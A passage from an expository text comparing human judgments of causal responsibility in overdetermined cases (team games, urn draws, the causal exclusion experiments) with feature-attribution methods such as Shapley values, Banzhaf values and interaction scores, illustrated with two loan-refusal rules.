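In one set of situations, the team needed A, B and at least one of C and D. A always failed, so the team always lost, and A's criticality never changed. A's mean responsibility rating was 48 out of 100 when two other results would have had to change to make A pivotal, 58 when one would have had to change, and 82 and 90 in the two situations where A was already pivotal. Criticality also affected ratings when pivotality stayed the same. In one pair of losses, A was rated 54 when more critical and 31 when less critical. In another pair, the ratings were 66 and 25.

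Across all situations, the mean ratings correlated at 0.77 with degree of responsibility alone, 0.67 with criticality alone, and 0.90 with a weighted combination of the two. But combining criticality with the plain but-for test instead reached 0.89. Degree of responsibility and the but-for test gave very similar predictions for these teams, so the experiment is better evidence for criticality than for counting the changes needed.

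The two measures give different results for cases 1 and 2. If an approval counts as a win and each fault as a failure, the first lender's applicants need both features to be clean, while the second lender's applicants need only one.

| | Case 1: either fault is enough | Case 2: it takes both faults |
|---|---|---|
| Criticality of each feature for approval | 1 | 1/2 |
| Pivotality of each fault in the refusal | 1/2 | 1 |

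Participants in the team game gave more weight to criticality here. When both players had failed, participants held A more responsible if the team had needed both to succeed (case 1) than if it had needed only one (case 2). In teams of four, they likewise blamed A more for a loss that A could have prevented only if the three other players had also succeeded than for one that A could have prevented alone. Degree of responsibility ranks these losses in the opposite order.

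The effect of criticality doesn't depend on judging people, which matters for decision models because a feature in a loan file can't be blamed as a player can. In *A Difference-Making Framework for Intuitive Judgments of Responsibility*, Lagnado and Gerstenberg report a version of the experiment about machine parts. They asked 38 people how far each component caused a machine to pass or fail a test, and the machines had the same structures as the teams in the earlier game. The ratings for components and players correlated at 0.95.

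In an earlier study by Spellman and Kincannon (2001), participants read about two people who shoot a third at the same moment. They rated each shooter as more of a cause when either shot alone would have killed than when both shots were needed. Ratings followed the same pattern for two fires. The comparison is flawed because a shot that kills alone is presumably a better shot than one that doesn't. The team games avoid this problem because a failure at clicking dots is the same failure whatever the team needed.

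People differ widely in how they weigh pivotality against criticality. Lagnado and Gerstenberg fitted a separate weight for each participant, where 0 means that only pivotality counts and 1 means that only criticality does. The mean weight was 0.42 for teams and 0.55 for machines, but individual weights covered the whole range from 0 to 1. Lagnado and Gerstenberg suggest that some people think blame should reflect only what a player could control, while others think it should explain what happened.

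### Ratings that don't add up to a fixed total

A simpler possible explanation for the triangle game results is that people divide a fixed amount of blame equally among everyone who failed. If any one of three failures is enough for a loss, equal division and degree of responsibility both give each player 1/3.

Zultan, Gerstenberg and Lagnado separated the two ideas in an experiment that Lagnado and colleagues review. The team wins if C and D both succeed and at least one of A and B does. A and B can therefore stand in for each other, while A and C can't. Compare three ways of losing in which A fails:

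| Who fails | Other changes before A is pivotal | Degree of responsibility of A |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C and D | 2 | 1/3 |
| A, B and D (C succeeds) | 1 | 1/2 |
| A, C and D (B succeeds) | 3 | 1/4 |

Three players fail in each of the last two rows, so equal division would give A the same blame in both. But participants blamed A more when C had succeeded than when B had. In the later experiments with teams and machines, A's rating was lower when B succeeded than when everyone failed, although fewer players were left to share the blame.

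The number of causes has some effect of its own on people's judgments. In the first experiment of *Predicting responsibility judgments from dispositional inferences and causal attributions* (Langenhoff, Wiegmann and colleagues, 2021), 40 participants saw how small political committees voted and judged how important one member's vote was. In one committee, all five members had to vote yes for the policy to pass, and all did. In another, one yes vote was enough, and only one member voted yes. The member's vote was decisive in both, but participants rated it 22 points more important, out of 100, when it was the only cause.

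A second experiment collected responsibility ratings from 208 participants for 170 votes. Langenhoff and colleagues fitted an equation to the ratings in which a rating rises by 13.5 points as pivotality goes from 0 to 1 and falls by 5.7 points for each voter who contributed to the outcome. Suppose one yes vote is enough. If we leave out any surprise about how people voted, the equation gives 68 points to a member who casts the only yes vote. If all five members vote yes, it gives each 34. These five ratings add up to 170 points, whereas dividing the original 68 points equally would have given each member about 14.

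People reduce each voter's responsibility when there are more causes, but by much less than a fixed total would require. The tasks allowed this because participants used a separate slider for each rating, and the ratings didn't have to add up to a fixed total. People asked to divide 100 points might answer differently. The finding is still a problem for methods such as Shapley values, whose scores must add up to a fixed total, because readers may take those scores as ratings.

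### The effect of how usual a cause is

When lightning starts a forest fire, people say the lightning caused it and don't mention the oxygen, although the fire needed both. The usual explanation is that oxygen is always there and lightning is rare. Psychologists call an event normal if it is common or if it follows the rules, and many studies have found that when an outcome requires two events, people give an abnormal event a higher causal rating.

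Icard, Kominsky and Knobe (2017), in *Normality and actual causal strength*, predicted the reverse for overdetermination. When either event alone is enough to cause the outcome, people should rate the abnormal event as less of a cause than the normal one. They called this effect abnormal deflation and found it in both studies they ran to test it.

Their prediction came from a model of how people imagine alternatives, an idea that Icard and Knobe (2016), in *Causality, Normality, and Sampling Propensity*, had set out a year earlier. People imagine normal events more often than abnormal ones. If they imagine the cause being absent, they check whether it was necessary, meaning that the outcome would have failed to happen without it. If they imagine it being present, they check whether it was sufficient, meaning that adding it would bring the outcome about. For a cause with probability p, the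 rating is

(1 − p) × necessity + p × sufficiency.

Suppose that 90% of loan applicants have high debt and 10% have a recent default, independently of each other. The lender refuses an applicant who has both. In case 1, each fault was sufficient for the refusal, and neither was necessary because the other was present. Each fault's rating is therefore its own probability, or 0.9 for the debt and 0.1 for the default.

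In case 2, both faults are necessary, and each is sufficient only if the other is present. The default gets 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.99, and the debt gets 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19. For the same applicant with the same two faults, people should therefore blame the refusal mainly on the debt if they know the first lender's rule, and mainly on the default if they know the second's.

Knobe and Icard reported a later experiment with 1,008 participants that supported two further predictions of the model. One is that breaking a rule raises a person's causal rating more if the other person also broke a rule. In the formula for case 2, lowering one cause's probability from 0.9 to 0.1 raises its rating by 0.08 if the other cause's probability is 0.9, but by 0.72 if it is 0.1. The experiment used outcomes that required both people's actions, so it supports the general model but doesn't test abnormal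 deflation again.

### Correlation across imagined alternatives

In 2023 Quillien and Lucas proposed a rival model that starts the same way. As Konuk, Quillien and Mascarenhas explain it in *Plural causes*, people imagine many alternative versions of what happened. In each version, every cause has a fixed probability of keeping its actual value. Otherwise it takes a new value, drawn according to how common that value is. Keeping actual values is called anchoring, because it makes the imagined versions stay close to the real one. People then work out the outcome of each version from the rule. In simple cases like these, a cause's rating is its correlation with the outcome across the versions.

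The table shows 100 imagined applicants for the same population as before, with no anchoring.

| Recent default | High debt | Imagined applicants | Case 1 | Case 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | 9 | refuse | refuse |
| yes | no | 1 | refuse | approve |
| no | yes | 81 | refuse | approve |
| no | no | 9 | approve | approve |

In case 1 the lender refuses all 10 applicants with a default and 81 of the 90 without one, so a default raises the refusal rate from 90% to 100%. The lender refuses all 90 applicants with high debt but only 1 of the 10 without, so high debt raises the rate from 10% to 100%. We convert these differences of 0.1 and 0.9 into correlations by multiplying by the standard deviation of the cause and dividing by that of the outcome. The standard deviation is √(0.1 × 0.9) = 0.30 for both causes and √(0.91 × 0.09) = 0.286 for refusal. The correlations are therefore about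 0.10 for the default and 0.94 for the debt.

In case 2 the two numbers swap. The lender refuses 9 of the 10 applicants with a default and nobody without one, while high debt raises the refusal rate only from 0 to 10%. This model therefore also gives the unusual cause a lower rating when either cause is enough and a higher rating when both are needed.

Anchoring makes the difference smaller but doesn't reverse it. If each fault keeps its actual value half the time, the default is present in 55% of the imagined versions and the high debt in 95%, because the applicant has both. In case 1, the correlations become 0.17 for the default and 0.66 for the high debt.

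If each fault occurs 50% of the time and there is no anchoring, every correlation is 0.58 in both case 1 and case 2. With anchoring at one half, each fault gets 0.45 in case 1 and 0.65 in case 2. Degree of responsibility also ranks case 2 higher, but people in the team games blamed players more for losses like case 1. The correlation model has nothing that corresponds to criticality, and it predicts judgments of how much something caused an outcome, which may differ from judgments of how responsible someone was.

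The two models disagree more clearly about other rules. In Konuk and colleagues' first experiment, participants watched a player draw a ball from each of three urns. The chances of drawing a coloured ball were 5%, 50% and 95%, and two coloured balls were enough to win. The player drew three coloured balls, so the win was overdetermined. With no anchoring, the correlation model gives about 0.90 to the 50% urn and 0.22 to each of the others. The formula from Icard and colleagues gives 0.49 to the 95% urn, 0.48 to the 50% urn and 0.05 to the 5% urn.

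Konuk and colleagues analysed answers from 356 participants, who rated the middle urn highest, with no significant difference between the other two. Quillien and Lucas had found the same pattern. The correlation model is clearly closer to this pattern, although its overall fit was modest. Its predictions correlated with the ratings at 0.54, compared with 0.24 for the model from Icard and colleagues.

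### Pairs of causes judged as one

Individualists and collectivists disagree about whether each overdetermining cause counts as a cause or only the pair does. In most earlier experiments, participants judged one cause at a time, so the results couldn't show what they thought of the pair. Konuk and colleagues had participants judge both. After a player drew three coloured balls and won, they rated from 1 to 9 how much they agreed that he won because of each single draw and because of each pair of draws.

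People seem to judge a pair of causes as a cause in its own right, rather than by adding or averaging their ratings of its members. Participants gave the 5% and 95% urns similar ratings, so under adding or averaging, pairing either of them with the middle urn should have given similar results. But participants rated the middle urn with the 95% urn clearly higher than the middle urn with the 5% urn. The correlation model also favours that pair when it treats "both balls are coloured" as one event and correlates it with winning, scoring the two pairs 0.95 and 0.16. The match isn't perfect, because participants put the 5% and 95% urns together last of the three pairs, while the model puts them second.

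Participants also tended to rate pairs above single draws, by more than either model predicts. This does not clearly support collectivism, since they accepted single draws as causes to some extent too. They may have preferred pairs because a longer answer describes more of what happened.

A second experiment, with 311 participants in the analysis, used a game that a player could win with either two purple balls, one each from urns A and B, or two yellow balls, one each from urns C and D. The chance of drawing a coloured ball was 70% from A, 10% from B, 20% from C and 90% from D. In one round the player drew all four coloured balls, so either pair alone was enough to win.

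Participants gave same-colour pairs a mean rating of 7.02 out of 9 and mixed pairs 4.90. Each sufficient pair therefore kept a high rating even though the other was also present. Neither model explained how strongly participants preferred same-colour pairs. Both models use only how the outcome varies across imagined rounds, and A with C scores high on that measure because a yellow ball from C usually comes with one from D. People apparently pay attention to how a rule groups its conditions. If so, they might judge a lender's rule differently depending on its wording, even if every applicant would get the same decision.

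The model from Icard and colleagues predicted lower single ratings in this round for the two unusual draws, B and C, but participants rated them slightly higher than the usual ones. Across all the questions about this round, the model's predictions had a correlation of −0.18 with the mean ratings, compared with 0.45 for the correlation model. These results don't directly contradict the two studies that found abnormal deflation, because the game mixes both kinds of rule. Either colour is enough to win, but each colour takes two balls.

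Results for losing rounds are harder to reconcile with abnormal deflation. When the player drew four white balls and lost, one white ball of each colour would have been enough for the loss, so the other two were redundant. But participants rated the causes as if losing required all four. They rated sets of three white balls higher than pairs (7.37 against 6.25), and gave higher ratings to white balls from urns that contained few of them.

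Konuk and colleagues tentatively suggest that people treat a loss the way English speakers interpret a negated plural. "The boys didn't do their homework" usually means that none of them did, although strictly, one boy who didn't do his is enough to make "the boys did their homework" false. When they added this assumption to the correlation model, its correlation with the ratings in that round rose from −0.38 to 0.82. They note a similar result in Gerstenberg and Icard's 2020 study of colliding billiard balls. When a positive outcome required two events and neither happened, people's ratings didn't fit the strict logical rule that either absence was enough to prevent the outcome.

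This matters for case 1, because you can describe the first lender as refusing anyone with either fault, or as approving only people with low debt and no default. The second description makes the refusal a failure to meet a joint condition, as in the billiard study. People who hear it might not rate the unusual fault lower, even though the lender's decisions are the same under both descriptions.

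### Ratings of an idle cause

In another round of the same game, the player drew coloured balls from A, B and D but not from C. The purple balls from A and B won the round, and the yellow ball from D was useless without one from C. Of the 311 participants, 171 gave D the lowest possible rating, and 260 gave the pair A and B the highest. Participants also rated a set of causes lower when D was added to it.

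Both models gave too much credit to sets that included D, because D helps the player win in many imagined rounds. Konuk and colleagues describe a standard remedy, which is to assume that people first decide which events were actual causes, perhaps by something like the held-fixed test, and only then rank them by how the outcome varies. This would give D exactly zero, but nearly half of the participants gave it a little more, possibly because it could have mattered in another round.

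D couldn't have won the round without C, so it is not quite a preempted backup like Billy's rock or the default in case 3. People might be more willing to give some credit to a backup that would have been enough alone. Either way, a model of their judgments needs the first step to handle case 3. The lenders in cases 1 and 3 make the same decision about every imagined applicant, so the correlations are identical.

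### Whether a second sufficient cause seems one too many

Some philosophical arguments assume that overdetermination is rare and that a theory implying it is everywhere must be wrong. The philosopher Jaegwon Kim used this assumption against the view that mental states have effects beyond those of the underlying brain states. He argued that if the brain state is enough to cause the effect, the mental state contributes nothing to it. Kim presented the assumption as almost too obvious to need defending.

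*Experiments on Causal Exclusion*, by Blanchard, Murray and Lombrozo, tested whether people without philosophical training agree. It used invented plants and rocks to keep people's beliefs about minds from affecting their answers. In one story, lizards that eat a plant called a yorgi get a disease of the arteries. Some participants read that all yorgis consist of the same kind of molecule. Others read that there are two kinds of yorgi, each with its own molecules that cause the disease in a different way. A lizard then eats a yorgi and falls ill. The question is whether it fell ill because it ate a yorgi or because of the molecules in that yorgi.

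In the first experiment, 68 participants had to choose one answer. They chose the plant more often when it came in two kinds. If Kim was right about ordinary intuitions, the plant should have looked less like a cause in that version, because it was no longer identical to one type of molecule.

In the second experiment, 322 participants could say that both answers were true, and most did. Across three wordings of the question, the share ranged from 76% to 91% when there was one kind of yorgi and from 60% to 74% when there were two. The wordings asked what "caused" the disease, what "made the difference" to it or what "physically produced" it. Kim's argument ought to be most persuasive for physical production, but that wording didn't make people significantly more likely to say that only the molecules were responsible.

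Fewer people accepted both causes when the effect was more detailed. In a third experiment, with 218 participants, the disease also came in two forms, one of which consisted of tiny holes in the artery lining. When there were two kinds of yorgi, 47% to 67% of participants still accepted both causes of the disease. Only 24% to 31% accepted both as causes of the holes, and most said that the molecules alone caused them.

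A yorgi and its molecules are the same thing described at two levels, so these pairs of causes differ from two vandals with separate rocks. Kim's principle explicitly allows overdetermination by independent causes. The experiments are therefore more relevant to features that overlap, such as an applicant's total debt and the individual loans that make it up, than to a debt and a default that happen to be in the same file.

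## How the Shapley value divides credit when either feature is enough

The Shapley value divides a fixed total, unlike the ratings in most of these experiments. Lloyd Shapley introduced it in 1953 to measure how much each player contributes in games where groups of players earn a payoff together.

Let v(S) be the payoff that a group S can earn without the other players. Line all the players up, let them join one at a time, and credit each with the change in the payoff when they join. A player's Shapley value is their average credit over all possible orders. Many orders put the same players ahead of player i, so the usual formula collects those orders together:

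φ(i) = sum over S of [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

Here n is the number of players, |S| is the number of players in S, and the sum covers every group S that does not include i. The first bracket is the share of player orderings in which exactly the members of S come before i.

Shapley proved that only this formula satisfies four axioms, which Kalai and Lifshitz (2025) list in *On Shapley Values and Threshold Intervals*:

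- Efficiency: the scores add up to the payoff of the whole group.
- Symmetry: two players get equal scores if they would add the same amount to any group.
- Null player: a player who adds nothing to any group gets zero.
- Additivity: if you add the payoffs of two games together, each player's score in the combined game is the sum of their scores in the two.

When the Shapley value is applied to a decision model, the features are the players. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2020) describes a version called Baseline Shapley, in which v(S) is the model's output when the features in S have the applicant's values and all the others have the baseline's. The scores add up to the model's output for the applicant minus its output for the baseline. For an applicant with both faults and a baseline with neither, this difference is 1 in both case 1 and case 2.

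| Order of entry | Case 1: debt | Case 1: default | Case 2: debt | Case 2: default |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debt, then default | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Default, then debt | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Average | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

In case 1, whichever fault enters first turns the approval into a refusal and gets all the credit. In case 2, the first fault changes nothing and the second gets all the credit. Each fault's average credit is 1/2 in both cases, so the applicant can't tell from the scores whether one repair would be enough or whether it takes two.

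With only two features, the Shapley value is the average of two simpler tests. In the first, a fault is added when the other is absent, which tests whether it is sufficient by itself. In the second, it is added when the other is already present, which is the but-for test. The faults in case 1 pass the first test and fail the second, and the faults in case 2 do the opposite. Either test would distinguish the two lenders, but the Shapley value doesn't because the average is the same for both.

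Changing the weights wouldn't help. The two faults are interchangeable, so by symmetry they get equal scores, and by efficiency those scores add up to 1. Any method that satisfies these two axioms must give each fault 1/2 in both cases.

*A Unifying Formal Approach to Importance Values in Boolean Functions* (Harder, Jantsch and colleagues, 2023) proves a more general result about yes-or-no rules: any unbiased importance score that meets the paper's basic conditions gives a feature the same importance in a rule and in its dual. Two rules are duals if you can turn one into the other by reversing every input and then reversing the output, as with "refuse if either fault is present" and "refuse if both are present". A score is unbiased if it gives a feature the same importance in a rule and in its negation, so it doesn't matter whether we explain refusals or approvals.

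A score with this property cannot distinguish case 1 from case 2. The Shapley value has the same symmetry for any number of features, because it averages over every order of the features, including each order's reverse. The feature that tips the decision under a rule in one order also tips it under the dual rule in the reverse order.

### Scores measured against a population

We can replace the faultless baseline with the even population from earlier, in which each fault occurs independently in half the applicants. Then v(S) is the refusal rate among applicants who share the features in S with our applicant.

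| Features known | Refusal rate, case 1 | Refusal rate, case 2 |
|---|---|---|
| neither | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| high debt only | 1 | 0.5 |
| recent default only | 1 | 0.5 |
| both | 1 | 1 |

In case 1, the first fault to enter raises the rate by 0.25 and the second adds nothing, so each fault gets the average, 0.125. In case 2, the first adds 0.25 and the second adds 0.5, so each gets 0.375.

The scores now differ only because the first lender refuses three times as many people, which leaves less to explain about any one refusal. Each fault still gets half of the total. Even this difference would disappear if about 87% of the second lender's applicants had each fault. It would then refuse 75% of them, and its scores would be 0.125 each, the same as the first lender's.

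### A score for pairs of features

Lundberg, Erion and Lee (2018), in *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles*, add a score for each pair of features. It measures how far the effect of the pair differs from the sum of the separate effects:

v(both) − v(debt alone) − v(default alone) + v(neither)

In case 1, against the faultless baseline, this quantity is 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1. In case 2 it is 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = +1. A negative value means the features overlap, and a positive one means they depend on each other. With more than two features, the Shapley interaction score averages this quantity over the groups of other features that might already be present.

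*From Decision Trees to Boolean Logic* (Nadel and Wettenstein, 2025) uses an equivalent definition that may be easier to picture. It is the default's Shapley value when the debt is always present minus its value when the debt is always absent. In case 1 this is 0 − 1 = −1, because the default matters only to people without high debt. In case 2 it is 1 − 0 = 1.

Lundberg and colleagues assign half of the interaction to each feature and subtract that half from the feature's Shapley value. They call the remainder the feature's main effect.

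| | Main effect of each fault | Interaction | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case 1, faultless baseline | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| Case 2, faultless baseline | 0 | +1 | 1 |
| Case 1, even population | 0.25 | −0.25 | 0.25 |
| Case 2, even population | 0.25 | +0.25 | 0.75 |

The first two rows describe the lenders well. In case 1, either fault is enough to produce the outcome, and the −1 corrects for counting the effect twice when both are present. In case 2, neither fault has any effect alone. With the even population, the main effects are the same under both rules, and only the interaction differs.

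A lender could use this score when choosing which reasons to put in a notice. In the example from Shanklin and colleagues, the notice left out a short credit history and high card utilisation, which mattered only together. The interaction score for those two features is +4, larger than any single feature's score.

The simple reading fails with three features. Suppose any one of three faults is enough for a refusal and the applicant has all three. Each pair then has an interaction of −1/2, and each fault has a main effect of 5/6, although it would have produced the whole refusal alone. If a refusal requires all three faults, each pair has an interaction of +1/2 and each fault has a main effect of −1/6, although no fault ever helps anyone get a loan. Scores for groups of three would fix this, but the number of scores grows quickly with the number of features. A model with 20 features has 190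 pairs alone.

### Shapley, Banzhaf and degree of responsibility

The Banzhaf value, which comes from work on voting power in the 1960s, replaces the average over orders with an average over groups. With n features, there are 2^(n−1) groups of the other features, and each counts equally. The Shapley value gives equal weight to each group size, then divides that weight among the groups of that size.

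Suppose an applicant has n faults and any one is enough for rejection. A fault then changes the outcome only when it is added to the empty set. The empty set has a weight of 1/n in the Shapley value and 1/2^(n−1) in the Banzhaf value, so each fault receives that much credit. Degree of responsibility also gives each fault 1/n, since the other n − 1 faults must be removed before it makes a difference.

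| The applicant's faults | Shapley | Banzhaf | Degree of responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, either enough | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 2, both needed | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |
| 3, any one enough | 1/3 | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| 10, any one enough | 1/10 | 1/512 | 1/10 |
| n, any one enough | 1/n | 1/2^(n−1) | 1/n |
| n, all needed | 1/n | 1/2^(n−1) | 1 |

The Banzhaf value doesn't satisfy efficiency. With ten sufficient faults, the ten scores add up to about 0.02, which leaves 98% of the refusal unexplained. Kalai and Lifshitz give a result that explains why the total is so small. Suppose each fault is present independently with probability p, and consider the probability that changing one fault would change the decision. The Banzhaf value is this probability when p is 1/2. The Shapley value, by a theorem of Guillermo Owen's, is its average over all values of p from 0 to 1. When any one of ten faults is enough,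 the probability is (1 − p)^9. At p = 1/2 this is only about 0.002, because some other fault is almost always present. The average is larger because it includes low values of p, where the other faults are often all absent and adding one would change the decision.

Only degree of responsibility separates "either enough" from "both needed". It can do so because it concerns one particular applicant. Harder and colleagues also study its average over all possible inputs, which they call blame. This is Chockler and Halpern's degree of blame with every input equally likely. In case 1, the debt feature scores 1/2 for the applicant with both faults, 1 for the one with only high debt, 0 for the one with only a default, and 1 for the one with a clean record, who would be refused if they had high debt. In case 2, the scores in the same order are 1, 0, 1 and 1/2. Both sets average 5/8, so even degree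 of responsibility doesn't distinguish the two lenders once it is averaged into a general importance for the feature.

The 1/n pattern can rank a serious reason below a less serious one. Suppose a lender deducts 100 points from anyone who has missed a card, mortgage or phone payment, however many of these they missed, and another 40 points for a short credit history. An applicant with all four faults gets a Shapley value of 40 for the short history and 33⅓ for each kind of missed payment. The short history ranks first, although any one of the missed payments would have led to the full 100-point deduction by itself.

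### Comparison with people's judgments

Icard and colleagues predicted that people prefer an unusual cause when the outcome needs both causes, and a usual one when either is enough. We can check whether Shapley values follow the same pattern in the population from that discussion, where 10% of applicants have a recent default and 90% have high debt.

In case 1 the lender refuses 91% of applicants. Learning of either fault raises the rate to 100%, so whichever fault is added first is credited with 0.09 and the other with 0. Averaged over the two orders, each gets 0.045. In case 2 the lender refuses 9% of applicants. Learning of the default raises the rate to 90%, while learning of the high debt raises it only to 10%. Averaged over the two orders, the default gets (0.81 + 0.90) / 2 = 0.855 and the debt gets (0.01 + 0.10) / 2 = 0.055.

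| | Shapley value | Formula from Icard and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Case 1: default (unusual) | 0.045 | 0.1 |
| Case 1: high debt (usual) | 0.045 | 0.9 |
| Case 2: default (unusual) | 0.855 | 0.99 |
| Case 2: high debt (usual) | 0.055 | 0.19 |

The Shapley value matches people's preference for the unusual cause in case 2, but not the reversal of that preference in case 1. In case 1 it gives the two faults equal credit whatever their probabilities, because either fault alone settles the decision. How much this mismatch matters depends on how robust the reversal is, and the evidence for the reversal is mixed.

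The mismatch is clearer in the team games, where participants blamed players more for losses like case 1. The Shapley value is the same in both cases with the faultless baseline. With the even population, it is lower in case 1, at 0.125 compared with 0.375 in the other case.

These comparisons are slightly unfair, since the participants were rating causes and the Shapley value divides a sum. A few studies have asked people to divide a sum. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, the paper that introduced SHAP, asked 52 people to divide money among three men who were paid according to the best score any of them achieved on a set of questions. The men got 5, 4 and 0 questions right, so they earned $5. This is close to overdetermination, because the second man alone would have earned $4. The but-for test credits the first man with $1 and the second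 with nothing. The Shapley value gives them $3 and $2, since they share the first $4 equally and the first man keeps the remaining $1.

Lundberg and Lee found that people's answers agreed much more closely with Shapley values than with two other methods, LIME and DeepLIFT. They reported the most common answer, so we can't tell how many people gave a different one.

Lundberg and colleagues tested something like case 2. They showed 34 people a model in which a patient's disease risk was high only with both a fever and a cough. The patient had both, which raised the risk from 20 to 80, and participants divided the 60 points between the two symptoms. The most common answer was an equal split, which is also the Shapley answer. But someone who had never thought about orders or groups would probably say the same, so the result isn't strong evidence for the formula.

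*Fairness through the Lens of Cooperative Game Theory* (de Clippel and Rozen, 2020) reports an experiment that can tell the two apart. Participants saw how much money each pair of three recipients could earn, and how much all three could earn together, and then divided the full amount among them. The recipients had earned their positions in a quiz in one version, got them at random in another, and were imaginary musicians who could play as a duo or trio in a third. The analysis covered 274 people.

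In one of the games, the second and third recipients are redundant with each other. The first recipient can earn $40 with either of them, and all three together also earn $40. The second and third earn nothing without the first.

| How the money was divided | First recipient | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | 67% | 17% | 17% |
| Equal split | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| Participants, quiz | 44% | 29% | 27% |
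| Participants, random positions | 46% | 28% | 26% |
| Participants, musicians | 54% | 22% | 23% |

On average, people's divisions fell between the Shapley value and the equal split, both here and in the other games. A mixture weighted 0.37 on the Shapley value and 0.63 on the equal split fitted the first two versions closely. For the musicians, the weight on the Shapley value rose to 0.61.

De Clippel and Rozen also tested the axioms and found that participants' average allocations mostly satisfied symmetry and additivity but clearly violated the null-player axiom. In a game where one recipient added nothing to any group, participants gave that recipient $11 to $13 out of $60 on average. Sympathy may explain some of this, because people may not want to leave a person with nothing. They have no reason to feel that way about a feature like a debt ratio.

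The experiment has a more basic gap for case 1. *Single-Player Coalitions in Cooperative Games* points out that de Clippel and Rozen's recipients were worth nothing alone, so no game had a player who was sufficient on their own. Participants also had to hand out the exact total, so the results don't show whether people would make shares add up if they didn't have to.

### Whether the scores should add up to the total

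Sundararajan and Najmi regard efficiency as part of the attribution problem. In their view, an explanation of why the applicant's output differs from the baseline's should account for the whole difference. There are good reasons for this view. For example, an applicant with ten faults, each sufficient on its own, who saw ten scores of 1/512 might reasonably suspect that the lender had another, undisclosed reason.

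The requirement also underlies the claim that SHAP is the only acceptable method of its kind. Lundberg and Lee consider methods that explain an output as a sum of one score per feature, and they impose three conditions: the scores must add up to the output, a missing feature must get zero, and a feature's score must never fall when the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much in every group. Only Shapley values satisfy all three. But *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) notes that the theorem takes v as given, so it doesn't settle what should replace the missing features.

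That choice can badly distort how credit is divided. Marques-Silva, Huang and Létoffé (2025), in *The Explanation Game*, give a model with two yes-or-no features that outputs 1 whenever the first feature is on. When the first is off, one version of their example outputs 1.5 if the second is on and −0.5 if it is off. With both features on, and all four combinations equally common, the average output is 0.75, so there is 0.25 to divide. The first feature adds 0.25 if it enters first. If it enters second, it lowers the average from 1.25 to 1, a change of −0.25. Its Shapley value is therefore 0, and the second feature gets the whole 0.25, even though the first feature alone guarantees the output.

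Marques-Silva and colleagues blame the averages used in the formula, and propose keeping the Shapley value but changing v. They use a logical definition of sufficiency, in which a set of features is sufficient if fixing their values guarantees the output. But this wouldn't distinguish the two lenders. If v is 1 for every set that guarantees the refusal and 0 for every other set, cases 1 and 2 give the same numbers as the faultless baseline, so all the scores are 1/2 again.

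Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues criticize the formula itself in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020). They start with the additivity axiom, which concerns adding two games together and is easy to confuse with efficiency. They see little meaning in the sum of two games, and quote a game theory textbook's description of the axiom as "not nearly so innocent as the other two". In their example, a model multiplies independent features that each average zero, and every feature gets an equal share of the output, whatever its value. If the two features are 0.1 and 100, the product is 10 and each gets 5.

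This is a fair complaint about such models, but dropping additivity wouldn't help with redundancy, because symmetry and efficiency already force the half-and-half split in cases 1 and 2. People's own divisions also mostly respected additivity, which slightly weakens the complaint.

Kumar and colleagues' other objection is about what people want from an explanation. Drawing on a review by the computer scientist Tim Miller, they argue that explanations answer questions of the form "why this rather than that?" The Shapley value averages the answers to many such questions. In case 1, the default's 1/2 is the average of 1, which is how much a default changes the output for someone with low debt, and 0, which is how much it changes the output for someone with high debt. The applicant has high debt and may not care what a default does to someone with low debt. The contrast is even stranger with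 a background population, because the applicant's result is compared with the first lender's average output of 0.75, which no applicant ever receives.

Kumar and colleagues illustrate the point with a beetle whose wings grow long at certain temperatures if it has either of two mutations. The philosopher Peter Lipton held that the temperature explains the long wings better than either mutation does, because long wings require the temperature but not any particular mutation. Kumar and colleagues say that sharing the credit among the temperature and the two mutations conflicts with this preference.

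For a beetle with both mutations, the conflict is smaller than they suggest. This case has the same structure as the game with two interchangeable partners, so the temperature gets 2/3 and each mutation gets 1/6, which is the ranking Lipton wanted. But Lipton thought the temperature was the better explanation even if we know which mutation was responsible. If a beetle with only one mutation is compared with a baseline that has no mutations and the wrong temperature, the Shapley value gives the temperature and the mutation 1/2 each. These scores don't reflect the fact that the other mutation could have replaced this one, because it is absent from both beetles.

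Defenders of SHAP can reply that its scores are meant to describe a model, not people's intuitions. Even if people rate an unusual fault lower in case 1, a lender's software need not do the same. This seems right as far as it goes, but the argument is harder for Lundberg and Lee to make, because they tested SHAP on the assumption that good explanations agree with those of people who understand the model. Readers also interpret the scores in their own ways. Kumar and colleagues cite a study by Harmanpreet Kaur and others in which many data scientists misunderstood what SHAP's output represented but relied on it to decide whether a model was ready to use.

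The reply doesn't cover cases 1 and 2, because there the missing information is about the model. Anyone can check which rule a lender uses by running its model, without asking what people think. The two faults' effects, each measured separately against the faultless baseline, add up to 2 in case 1 and to 0 in case 2. Requiring the scores to total 1 lowers the first sum and raises the second, so the scores no longer show which rule the lender used. A lender that wants scores with a fixed total can still show the difference by also reporting the interaction score.

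## Correlated features and the values used in place of missing ones

The Shapley formula uses the model's output for every subset of the features, but most models can't run on part of an application. To find out what the debt ratio contributes by itself, we still have to put a value in the default column. The two usual rules for choosing that value give the same answer when features are independent, so the choice made no difference to the even population in cases 1 and 2. How correlated features share the credit, however, depends on the rule.

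Let f be the model and S the set of features we treat as known. Write x for the applicant's values and X for the values of someone drawn at random from the background population. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, compare two definitions of v(S):

- Marginal rule: v(S) = E[ f(x_S, X_rest) ]
- Conditional rule: v(S) = E[ f(x_S, X_rest) | X_S = x_S ]

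E is an average over the population, and the vertical bar restricts it to people who match the applicant on the known features. Both rules keep the applicant's known values and replace the missing ones with other people's. Under the marginal rule these values can come from anyone, but under the conditional rule they come only from people who match.

In case 4, the model reads the debt ratio but not the grade computed from it. We simplify both to yes/no columns that always agree, with "yes" for half of all applicants. For an applicant with "yes" in both, v(S) is as follows.

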